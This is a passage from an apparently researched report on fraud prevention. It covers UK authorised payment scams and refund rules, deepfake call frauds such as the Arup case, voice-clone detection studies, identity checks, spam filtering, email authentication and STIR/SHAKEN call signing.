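| Other impersonation | Redirection | £55.8m | £36.9m |
| Goods that never arrive | Malicious payee | £51.1m | £118.1m |
| Fake investment | Malicious payee | £109.4m | £221.5m |
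| Romance | Malicious payee | £17.8m | £39.2m |
| Fee for a promised larger sum or a deposit | Malicious payee | £22.2m | £58.4m |

Redirection losses fell from about £220 million to £139 million, while malicious payee losses rose from about £200 million to £437 million. Scams involving fake chief executives have attracted much attention since the engineering firm Arup lost a large sum to deepfakes on a video call, but they accounted for 197 cases and about 1% of authorised losses in 2025. UK Finance's categories do not distinguish scams that used AI from those that did not, so the table cannot show how much AI contributed to either trend.

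### What banks detect

Banks blocked £1.68 billion of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. Detection has also improved, with banks stopping 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025, up from 61% in 2016. These figures rely on the banks' own counts of blocked attempts and leave out the cost of genuine payments blocked by mistake.

Detection works well here partly because a thief behaves differently from the card's owner. The thief may buy from an unfamiliar device or place. When a bank is unsure, it can ask the customer, who knows whether they made the payment. A false alarm then only briefly inconveniences the customer.

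That question is much less useful in authorised fraud, because the customer is using their own phone and, when the bank asks, confirms that they want to pay. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) points out that the manipulation starts long before any payment, on social media and phone networks that banks cannot see. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, usually small at first, so the later, larger ones looked less unusual.

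The recipient's bank has more evidence than the payer's bank, because it may see strangers' money arrive in an account and leave again quickly. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that many firms had strengthened monitoring of incoming payments since 2023, mainly to find mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money.

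Bank staff sometimes notice scams that software would miss. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when they suspect a customer is being deceived. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch to withdraw money to meet a demand for another £15,000. Staff raised the alarm, and police arrested two men waiting outside in a van. The scheme prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025, but that is small compared with the total for authorised fraud, and most victims now pay through an app without meeting anyone.

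### Name checks and delays

Before 2020, a British bank typically sent a transfer to whatever account number the customer had entered, even if the name was wrong. With Confirmation of Payee, the payer's bank checks with the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account, and shows the payer the result before the money moves. The largest banking groups began introducing it in 2020, covering around 90% of transfers on the main payment systems, and other firms followed in 2023 and 2024.

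The name check suits redirection fraud, because a criminal who poses as a solicitor seldom has an account in the solicitor's name. It offers little protection against a malicious payee, whose name can match. As one would expect, redirection losses halved between their 2021 peak of about £284 million and 2025, while malicious payee losses grew. But UK Finance credits public campaigns and payment warnings with much of the fall in bank and police impersonation, and the name check had no comparison group. The payer can also ignore a mismatch, so a criminal who explains it away still gets paid.

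Firms also began to hold suspicious payments for review. This helps most when the scam depends on urgency, such as when a caller says the customer's savings are at risk and must be moved to a "safe account" at once. It is less likely to help someone who has believed in a fake romance for months. Because banks delay only some payments, the benefit also depends on a detector choosing the right ones.

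In PSR's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of adults said they would accept slight payment delays for the sake of safety, although agreeing with a survey statement is easier than waiting for a payment. One firm told Frontier Economics that it lost about half as much as it had forecast after it introduced payment holds, new detection models, better warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money. This comparison relies on the firm's own forecast and does not separate the effect of the holds from that of the other measures.

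Marketplaces could make purchase scams, which made up 71% of authorised cases in 2025, harder to carry out by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive. A dishonest seller then gains nothing from a convincing advertisement, so criminals persuade buyers to pay by bank transfer outside the platform. UK Finance wants the law to require marketplaces to verify sellers and provide secure payments. Its members would benefit if other industries took on more of the cost of fraud, but the proposal targets the step that these scams depend on.

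### Making banks repay

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster deceives into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, and can deduct up to £100, but neither exception applies to a customer whose vulnerability made it harder to resist the scam. In 2023, members of an earlier voluntary code refunded 68% of losses, while firms outside it refunded 17%.

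Like the liability shift for cards, the rule puts the cost on firms that can fix a security weakness. Previously, firms that received stolen money generally paid nothing, even when they had opened the fraudster's account. Frontier Economics found that firms outside the old code made the largest changes, and that many firms strengthened their checks on incoming money.

The evaluation compared scams in the year after the rule with those between April and December 2023, using data from firms that handle 95% of transfers on Faster Payments, Britain's main instant payment system. Adjusted for seasonal patterns, monthly losses were about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116.

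The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Frontier Economics compared firms with one another instead. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by 23% at most, and some not at all. This pattern would be expected if financial exposure drove the improvement. However, unusually high rates would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, and firms with weak controls had the most room to improve. Fraud might also have grown without the rule, in which case the estimate of the rule's benefit is too low.

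Differences in how scams are dated may explain why Frontier Economics found a 21% fall while UK Finance reported a 19% rise in 2025. UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happened. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 cases probably began before the rule. The evaluation also included only losses that victims reported within six months, so it provides little evidence about investment scams, the largest category of loss. Delayed reports are a weaker explanation for the further rise in early 2026, since most other scams come to light sooner.

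Data from PSR (2026) give no sign that expecting refunds made people careless, which was one worry about the policy. Over the first 18 months, firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, £316 million, and rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. Some firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to enforce, which may keep rejections low. But only 23% of adults in the regulator's survey had heard of the policy, so few people could have relaxed because of it. About half of the victims who got no refund had not tried to get one.

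A refund does not take the money back from the criminal. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims, so the rule reduces crime only as far as the cost of refunds leads firms to prevent it.

### Payments outside the rule

The refund rule does not cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. International losses from personal accounts were fairly stable between 2020 and 2023, but Frontier Economics estimates that they rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though that growth began before the rule and partly reflects the wider use of cryptocurrency.

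If the rule caused the whole international increase, most of its net benefit disappears. Frontier Economics starts with the £73 million annual reduction, adds £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report, and subtracts £39 million for the international increase. This leaves £52 million, against extra costs to firms of £44 million to £56 million a year. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million, not counting the distress victims were spared.

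Which? (2026), a consumer group, pointed to sharp growth in international transfers and in transfers between accounts at the same bank, both also outside the scheme. Those routes account for only part of the recent rise, since £77 million of the £92 million increase in authorised losses that UK Finance recorded in 2025 went through Faster Payments. Some of that £77 million went to cryptocurrency exchanges, and some dated from before the refund rule. The regulator planned to open a formal consultation on its policy in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

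## Cloned voices and faces on live calls

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals HK$200 million (about £20 million, or $25.6 million) after a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The fraud cost more than three times as much as all the fake chief executive scams that UK Finance recorded in 2025 combined.

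### The Arup fraud

The fraud began in mid-January with a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but joined a video call and then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over about a week. Police told the broadcaster RTHK (2024) that the employee was the only real person on the call.

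The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator from June 2024, says police believed that the criminals had made the video in advance from public footage and recordings of the officer, so the employee and the "officer" never interacted, although many retellings imply that the fakes could hold a conversation. The criminals ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. This fits the victim's recollection in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the "officer" mostly gave instructions and left in a hurry. Four months later, criminals used altered public footage in a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes to take almost HK$4 million from another company in the city.

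The Arup employee discovered the fraud after raising the payments with headquarters, according to the design magazine Dezeen. Police received a report on 29 January, about two weeks after the first message, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Ho and colleagues, whose paper on deepfake calls was the source of the opening example of the finance clerk, instead say that the fraud surfaced weeks later when someone reconciled the accounts, which seems inconsistent with these dates.

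Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the criminals had not compromised any of the firm's systems. The video only had to convince the employee that the chief financial officer had ordered the payments, which the employee then authorised using genuine access.

Calling the real officer on a number from the company's own directory would have made the video irrelevant, as would a rule requiring a second person to confirm the order independently. Arup declined to give details during the police investigation, so it is unclear whether it lacked such rules or the employee bypassed them.

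### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each. In the first of two experiments, 304 listeners, who were not told that some voices were synthetic, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two different people with similar voices for the same person, so they were not just answering "same" to everything.

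In the second experiment, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Earlier studies, which used older cloning methods, found accuracies of 70% to 80%, but they were designed differently, so the comparison is rough.

A listener with these averages would flag 60.8% of cloned voices and 32.6% of genuine callers on the telephone. If one call in 1,000 came from a clone, the formula for the value of an alarm implies that only about one flagged call in 540 would be a clone.

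Real calls differ from the experiment in ways that could make fakes easier or harder to detect. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and people did better with longer ones. Listeners did not know the speakers, whereas an employee may know an executive's voice well. But participants in the second experiment were listening for fakes, and a busy employee usually is not.

For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four scam-call openings, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize, and had human speakers and a speech generator deliver each one in a calm and an urgent tone. The 22 participants classified the 16 clips as human or AI with 37.5% accuracy, worse than guessing. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

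The result comes from two synthetic and two human voices, so it may not hold for others, and the synthetic voices were not clones of anyone the participants knew. The participants' reasons are more informative. They relied on pauses, filler words and signs of emotion, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions, which a scammer can do just as easily.

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at judging whether speech was real. The researchers hope that more specialised training could teach people to use the differences their brains pick up. Any such skill would have to keep up as the generators improve. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, judged that AI-generated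 faces and voices had improved during 2025 far more than many experts expected.

### Software that listens to the call

Detection software could check a call in progress and warn the person before they act. Barrington and colleagues point out that most existing techniques examine recordings after the event, and that monitoring every call would raise privacy concerns.

Ho and colleagues, at the Vector Institute in Toronto, identify five assumptions behind detectors, all of which are weakening:

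- **Seams:** a pasted-in face leaves traces where it meets the background. Newer models generate the whole frame, so there is no seam.
- **Frequency patterns:** each generator leaves a characteristic pattern in the image data. Newer generators leave patterns that older detectors have never met.
- **Movement:** synthetic video flickers or drifts from frame to frame. Current models largely avoid this.
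- **Biological signs:** fake faces lack the faint colour changes that blood flow causes in skin. High-resolution models can now imitate these as well as blinking.
- **Survival:** the traces remain visible after transmission. Researchers have tested this assumption least, and it matters most on calls, because conferencing software compresses the picture.

The published accuracy figures come mostly from recorded media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on fakes that had circulated on social media, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. One advocate of detection is Colman, who heads the detection company Reality Defender and wrote *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*. Colman reports accuracy of 94% to 96% for real-time systems that analyse voice, video and behaviour together, but only under optimal conditions, and says that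 detectors lose 45% to 50% of their accuracy on real-world fakes. Colman proposes retraining them constantly, and so accepts a permanent arms race.

A human listener may not catch the fakes that detection software misses. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large study, run as a game, in which people and detectors tended to fail on the same types of fake. A detector and an attentive employee therefore provide less protection together than two independent layers would.

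Reported attacks also seem to be rare, which makes most alarms false. Hong Kong police received only three reports of fraud involving deepfakes between January and November 2024, according to a later government reply. The legislator who prompted the June 2024 reply had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there. Some victims may not have reported the crime or realised that AI was involved.

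Ho and colleagues conclude that detectors should look for deception as well as synthesis. They propose software that would check whether a request fits the caller's role, whether the conversation follows normal patterns, and how much pressure the caller applies. This could catch a human impostor as well as a synthetic one. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown it prevents more fraud than existing detectors, and that an attacker who imitates a normal conversation leaves nothing for it to detect.

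Their proposal for measuring defences is useful whichever approach wins. A test should record what people do, and compare them with people who have no defence:

benefit = share of attacks stopped with the defence − share stopped without it.

If employees refuse 60% of fraudulent requests unaided and 75% with a detector, the detector has added 15 percentage points, although a vendor could truthfully report that 75% of attacks failed.

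### Controls outside the call

An employee who receives a payment request on a live call can check it by hanging up and calling the executive back on a number from a directory that existed before the request. The employee reads out the amount and the account, and releases the money only if the executive confirms both. To defeat this check, a criminal has to control the executive's phone or tamper with the directory, and a more convincing voice clone helps with neither. The number must not come from the suspicious message, and an incoming call does not count, because callers can falsify the number that a phone displays. The rule must also cover confidential deals, because the story of a secret transaction gave the Arup employee a reason not to ask anyone.

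Under two-person approval, one employee enters a payment and another has to release it. If a fake call fools each person 20% of the time, independently, it fools both 4% of the time. But if the second person only asks the first whether the payment is genuine, the fake call still succeeds close to 20% of the time. The success rate also stays high if both attend the same fake meeting, so the second approver should confirm the payment through a separate channel.

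**Limits on what a call can authorise.** A company can accept requests made on a call but never release money, add a new recipient or change a supplier's bank details on the basis of the call alone. The payment system enforces this rule, so an employee cannot waive it under pressure. Any cap on payments should apply to totals, because a criminal can get under a cap on single payments by splitting the sum. The Arup payments averaged about HK$13 million each but HK$40 million per account. A weekly cap on all money sent to new recipients would make splitting less effective.

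**Signed payment instructions.** The executive approves each payment on a device that holds a private key, much as a passkey does. The device produces

s = Sign(private key, (recipient, account, amount, serial number)),

and the payment system rejects any instruction that lacks a valid signature or repeats an old serial number. The signature must come from the person whose authority the payment needs. If the Arup employee had held the only signing key, the fake officer could have persuaded the employee to use it. A signature also offers no protection when the executive is the one deceived. In October 2026, criminals posing as the chairman of a Singapore-based firm on WhatsApp persuaded its chief executive to send $36.3 million for a fake acquisition, as described in IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). Confirmation from the real chairman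 would have been the relevant control.

The evidence that these controls stop deepfake fraud consists of case reports. The table lists four, taken from Ho and colleagues and from reporting on Arup.

| Target | Fake | What exposed or stopped it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK energy firm, 2019 | Chief executive's cloned voice | A follow-up call that made the request look suspicious | €220,000 |
| Arup, 2024 | Recorded video meeting | The employee contacted headquarters | HK$200 million |
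| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive's cloned voice | A question that only the real chief executive could answer | None |
| Japanese IT company, 2026 | Job applicant posing as a real executive on video | The applicant withdrew when told to attend in person | None; no job offer |

Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* says that procedural controls have prevented deepfake fraud in the documented cases. The cases don't fully support this. The first two companies discovered the fraud only after losing the money. At Ferrari, an executive who was already suspicious thought of a good question, and a less suspicious one might not have asked it. Only the Japanese company's demand to meet in person worked as a fixed condition, and it protected a hiring decision. The sample is also skewed, because frauds blocked by a detector or a routine callback are unlikely to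 make the news.

The stronger argument for these controls is that they cover impersonation by any means, including by people who use no AI. Criminals are likely to respond by faking the confirmation too. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced the indictment of three people accused of using AI to pose as executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million from companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The charges remain unproven. A fake lawyer can appear to independently confirm a fake executive's order, so the company has to choose the second source itself.

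### Voice recognition at banks

Some banks identify telephone customers by voice. The system stores a numerical summary of the customer's voice, v, compares it with the caller's voice, x, and accepts the caller if

similarity(x, v) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the bank sets. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more customers who have a cold or a bad line. A caller needs no password, which suggests a hardened login, but the system is a detector. Its only evidence is likeness, and likeness is what a cloning tool produces.

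Experiments with human listeners do not measure how often a bank's software would accept a clone. But Barrington and colleagues needed only two recordings to clone each speaker's voice, and many customers have posted more speech than that online. SecureWorld's *Three Seconds of Audio Is Enough*, an opinion article in the trade press, calls voice matching "a liability rather than a control".

NIST's 2025 guidelines require more than one kind of proof at level 2 and above, so a matching voice alone cannot give access to an account. A bank that followed the same principle could let a caller with a recognised voice hear a balance but require a passkey or an approval in the bank's app before moving any money.

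Banks have responded partly with more detection. Colman says that more than 100 financial institutions have added systems that track how customers type and move around an app. Voice cloning cannot imitate these patterns, but the systems do not help when the genuine customer is using the app on a fake caller's instructions. Colman also lists measures closer to hardening, such as delays before large transfers and confirmation through a channel agreed in advance.

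### Identity checks by selfie and document

When someone opens an account online, the provider often asks for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software checks the document, compares the two faces and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera.

Attackers can hold a picture or a screen up to the camera, which is called a presentation attack. They can also bypass the camera and feed synthetic video directly into the checking system, which is called an injection attack. SecureWorld describes injection as harder to catch because the attacker never shows the camera a physical object. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to get online loans. The loans totalled HK$200,000 over about ten months, which suggests that criminals were using the method on a small scale well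 before the Arup fraud.

NIST's revision added requirements for detecting injection attacks, and the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published matching criteria in 2026, as Biometric Update reported. According to iProov (2025), which sells face verification and benefits from strict rules of this kind, if nobody supervises a check live, providers at NIST's second level for identity checks must also detect presentation attacks and analyse submitted media for signs of AI generation.

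These safeguards rely much more on detection than NIST's login rules do, because a new customer has no key yet and the provider has to establish their identity another way.

Providers can still harden parts of the process. They can accept video only from a camera or app that proves its integrity with a cryptographic key, which makes injection harder. They can also read the chip in a modern passport, where the issuing state has signed the holder's photograph, so a forger cannot substitute another face. Neither step proves that the applicant is the passport's owner, which still depends on comparing faces. Requiring a branch visit removes the synthetic video but excludes customers who cannot easily travel.

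### Families and small firms

A parent who gets a call from a child in trouble has no payment department, second approver or list of authorised recipients. A man in Hong Kong lost about $1.2 million to criminals who imitated his father in WhatsApp voice notes, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*. A sole trader is in a similar position because the same person takes the call and makes the payment.

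Some hardening also works for families and small firms. Hong Kong police advise people to verify with a phone call when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording. A voice note leaves time for this, but a distressed caller who begs the listener not to hang up leaves much less. Families can also agree on a code word, as the TechRadar article recommends. Cloning a voice does not reveal the word, but somebody has to remember to ask for it, and a frightened relative may accept an excuse or say the word first. A firm with two people can set up two-person approval, and anyone can ask their bank for a lower transfer limit or lock away savings.

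These measures work only if people set them up before the call, and most calls come without warning. Detection therefore has a larger role at home than in a finance department. Call screening lets a phone or network label or block suspicious calls before anyone answers, and it can use a number's history without judging the voice. Banking apps can also warn customers after the call has begun, before the money moves. Such warnings may have contributed to the fall in bank and police impersonation in Britain.

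False alarms do a family little harm as long as the warning tells them to ring back instead of asking them to decide whether the voice is real. Older people may need that advice most. In the game described in the survey of AI-generated voices, older participants were more easily fooled than younger ones, and IT experience gave no advantage.

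## Spam filters and the authentication of senders and callers

Detection gives a family weak protection against a cloned voice, but it has protected email users from spam (unwanted bulk email) for more than two decades. In October 2023, Google said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). On those figures, at most about 15 million a day reached Gmail users.

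### From word counts to sender reputation

Early filters applied fixed rules, such as blocking any message that contained a certain phrase. In the early 2000s many switched to word statistics. For each word, the filter divides the share of spam that contains it by the share of genuine mail that contains it, then multiplies the results:

odds of spam = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

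Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. If a drug's name appears in 10% of spam and 0.1% of genuine mail, its ratio is 100. If "meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 10% of genuine mail, its ratio is 0.2. A message with both words has odds of 20 to 1, or about a 95% chance of being spam.

Spammers control what their messages say, so they have tried to evade filters by misspelling telltale words, adding harmless text or putting the message in a picture. Filters that keep learning can adapt to such changes. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes filters that generate new rules from incoming mail, score each message and treat it as spam if the score passes a threshold.

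Filters also began to use evidence that is harder to change, such as an email provider's record of how recipients have treated past mail from a particular server or domain (the part of an address after the @). A spammer can easily rewrite a message, but needs time to build a good record for a domain. When recipients press the "report spam" button, they add to that record and give the filter a steady supply of corrected examples.

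### Why filters have kept their advantage

An email provider can see patterns across a whole campaign that a recipient cannot see from one email. On 17 March 2026, Microsoft observed more than 1.5 million malicious messages going to over 179,000 organisations in 43 countries. The sender names were all unusually long and stuffed with keywords, which suggested that one tool had produced them. Once a provider recognises such a pattern, it can block the remaining copies and remove those it has already delivered.

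Spam filter mistakes also usually do little harm. A missed spam message usually takes the recipient a few seconds to deal with, and a genuine message that the filter wrongly flags can wait in the spam folder. In 2015 Google said that under 0.05% of wanted mail landed there; its 2023 announcement gave only the catch rate. Because so much email is spam, alarms are also far more reliable than they would be for fake phone calls. If half of incoming mail were spam, a filter with those two rates would be right in more than 99.9% of its alarms.

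The economics of spam help the defender too. Let m be the share of messages that get past the filter, r the share of those that earn the spammer money, v the average amount earned and k the cost of sending one message. Spam pays only if

m × r × v > k.

A filter that stops 99.9% of spam reduces m to 0.001, so the spammer must send 1,000 times as many messages to earn what they would without a filter. Repeated attempts help the attacker against many defences, but here each extra message also gives the filter another training example.

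Spammers still adapt. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, and the monthly total fell from 2.9 billion in January to 2.6 billion in March. Over the same months, phishing emails with QR codes, which hide a link from software that reads only text, grew from 7.6 million to 18.7 million a month. Attackers also switched rapidly between types of attachment, apparently to find out which ones the filters missed. These figures count only what Microsoft caught, so a rise can mean more attacks or better detection, and they do not measure how many phishing emails reached an inbox.

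### What sender authentication proves

Email's original design lets a sender type any address in the "From" line. Three later standards let the receiving server check it:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server signs the message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the domain vouches for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
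- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the receiving server checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line.

DMARC is necessary because SPF checks a return address that readers normally never see, and a DKIM signature can come from any domain. Without it, a fraudster could pass both checks with a domain of their own while displaying a bank's address. The rule is:

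pass = (SPF valid and its domain matches "From") or (DKIM valid and its domain matches "From").

The domain's owner also publishes a policy that asks receiving servers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

None of this shows that the sender is honest. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like the bank's, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check. A message from a hacked account also passes, because it comes from the genuine server.

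### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication for all incoming mail. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75%. From February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo set stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to their users. EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication for Bulk Senders* reports that these senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer a one-click way to unsubscribe, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%, or 15 per 5,000 messages.

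Google's Neil Kumaran later said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, according to the blog mundo1phone (2024). Gmail said it was blocking about that much mail every 18 days in 2023. Kumaran also said that 50% more bulk senders had started to follow good security practice, so part of the drop came from legitimate senders who fixed their settings. The figures do not show how much phishing the rules prevented.

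The rules were also lenient at first. Google accepted a DMARC policy of "none", which asks receiving servers to take no action against messages that fail the DMARC check. Enforcement began gradually. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Gmail became stricter in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

### Why the telephone is harder

A phone company has much less evidence than an email provider. It must decide whether to connect a call before anyone speaks, so it has no content to examine, and callers can spoof (falsify) the number on the screen. The recipient also cannot retrieve a wrongly blocked call the way they can retrieve an email from a spam folder.

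The United States responded with a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN, which Congress backed with a law in 2019. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, required most providers to introduce it on their internet-based networks by June 2021. The caller's provider signs a record containing the caller's number and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The record travels with the call, and the recipient's provider checks the signature before deciding whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

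The grade definitions come from the FCC's *Order* (2024). The figures for robocalls (automated calls) come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of providers that buy TransNexus' software.

| Grade | What the signing provider vouches for | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has a right to use the number | 1.6% |
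| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the number | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad | 7.8% |

The grades are somewhat informative, since a call graded C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A. But A grades were much more common, so roughly two-fifths of the graded robocalls had an A. Among the ten providers with the largest share of robocalls in their signed calls, 71% of signed calls had an A.

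Only 54.8% of the calls in the TransNexus data arrived with a signature, though that was the highest share yet. The share of all calls with an A attestation was 33.8%, up from 30.1% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older network loses its signature. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services, found that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers carried a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

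Signing has not made robocalls rare. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports 44.5 billion in the first ten months of that year, just under 2% more than a year earlier, although monthly volume fell 24% between April and October. Consumers sent the FCC 906,622 robocall complaints between 2020 and 2024, which In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. Neither number measures fraud directly, because robocalls include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders, and people may stop complaining without receiving fewer calls.

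Even a correct A grade has the same limit as a DMARC pass. The FCC wrote in October 2025 that authentication can show whether a number is fake but often does not identify the caller.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls to voters there played a message in a clone of President Biden's voice. The message urged Democrats to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election.

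The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) traces the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The recording cost $150. Kramer chose a caller ID number belonging to the family of a local Democrat who was leading a campaign to support Biden, and told the calling company whom to call and when. Angry or confused recipients called the number that evening, which is how its owner discovered the fraud.

Lingo Telecom, the provider that put some of the calls on the network, signed 3,978 of them with an A-level attestation. Instead of checking the number, Lingo relied on its customer's 16-year record and on the customer's certification that it checked callers' right to use their numbers. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the false attestation made other providers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

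A provider that verified the number would have found that the caller had no right to use it, however closely the voice resembled Biden's, so the defence did not need a better voice detector. Investigators also identified the source from call records without needing to analyse the audio, although Kramer had told the person who made the recording that nobody could trace a spoofed call.

On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls, and told other providers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it failed to do so within 48 hours. On 8 February the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial" voice cover AI-generated voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo paid $1 million in a settlement that also required it to tighten its checks.

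Criminal law was less effective. A jury acquitted Kramer of all state charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The League of Women Voters won a separate federal civil case against Kramer, who never appeared in court.

### Does AI-written email defeat the filter?

By April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam, but only 14% of emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain money or documents, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The security company and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago assumed that people had written nearly all spam sent before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and used those emails to calibrate software that recognises AI text. Both figures come from the most precise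 detector.

The lead researcher told Columbia Engineering that attackers used AI mainly to correct their language and produce several versions of the same message, without changing their methods. Another of the researchers, Asaf Cidon, said in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) that AI-written spam was not a worry as long as it remained text-based. Barracuda had caught all the emails in the study, so the study shows that AI text does not always get past filters, but it does not show how much of it does.

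Filters that depend on wording lose accuracy. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing emails resembled genuine mail more closely than older phishing did. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a test in which established filters, including Gmail's, became substantially less accurate after an AI model reworded the emails. It also found that large language models detect phishing well but depend on metadata, such as the sender. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed text-message scams posted on Reddit and found that more than 95% shared their meaning with others but not their sentence structure.

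Emails written for one person are a harder case. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university. Automatically personalised emails got 10.0% of recipients to click, compared with 3.9% for generic ones. The personalised emails cost about three cents each.

Whether such emails are worth sending depends on how many get past the filter. If it stopped 99.9% of them, each delivered email would cost the attacker $30 and each click $300. If it stopped half, the costs would be six cents and 60 cents. Google's catch rate doesn't show which case is closer to reality, because most of the mail it covers is bulk mail. Microsoft counted 10.7 million business impersonation emails in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.1% of its phishing total, so a filter could miss every one and still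 catch more than 99.8% of phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues quote a Barracuda estimate that targeted phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches.

These emails also give a filter little to examine. More than four in five of the opening messages that Microsoft saw were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?", and the request for money presumably came later. Filters keep most of their advantage against bulk spam even when attackers use AI, because the sender, the links and the volume still reveal the campaign. That advantage is weaker against small campaigns, which do the most damage per email, and personalisation that once took a person half an hour no longer limits how many of them attackers can run.

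### Why filters need verified senders

Without authentication, a spammer could send mail under a bank's domain, and recipients' complaints would count against the bank. The provider would then have to let the forgeries through or block the bank's genuine mail. DMARC lets the provider separate the two, so that a domain's reputation depends only on mail it sent. The 0.3% complaint limit in the 2024 rules relies on this, because otherwise a domain's complaint rate would include complaints about forged mail.

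An attacker can respond by registering a new domain, but it has no record, so the provider can treat its mail with suspicion until it builds one. Building a good record takes time and money, and complaints can destroy it within hours. This defence is weakest against a hacked account, which has its owner's good reputation. Czybik and colleagues assumed that a realistic attacker would use either a hacked account or a lookalike domain.

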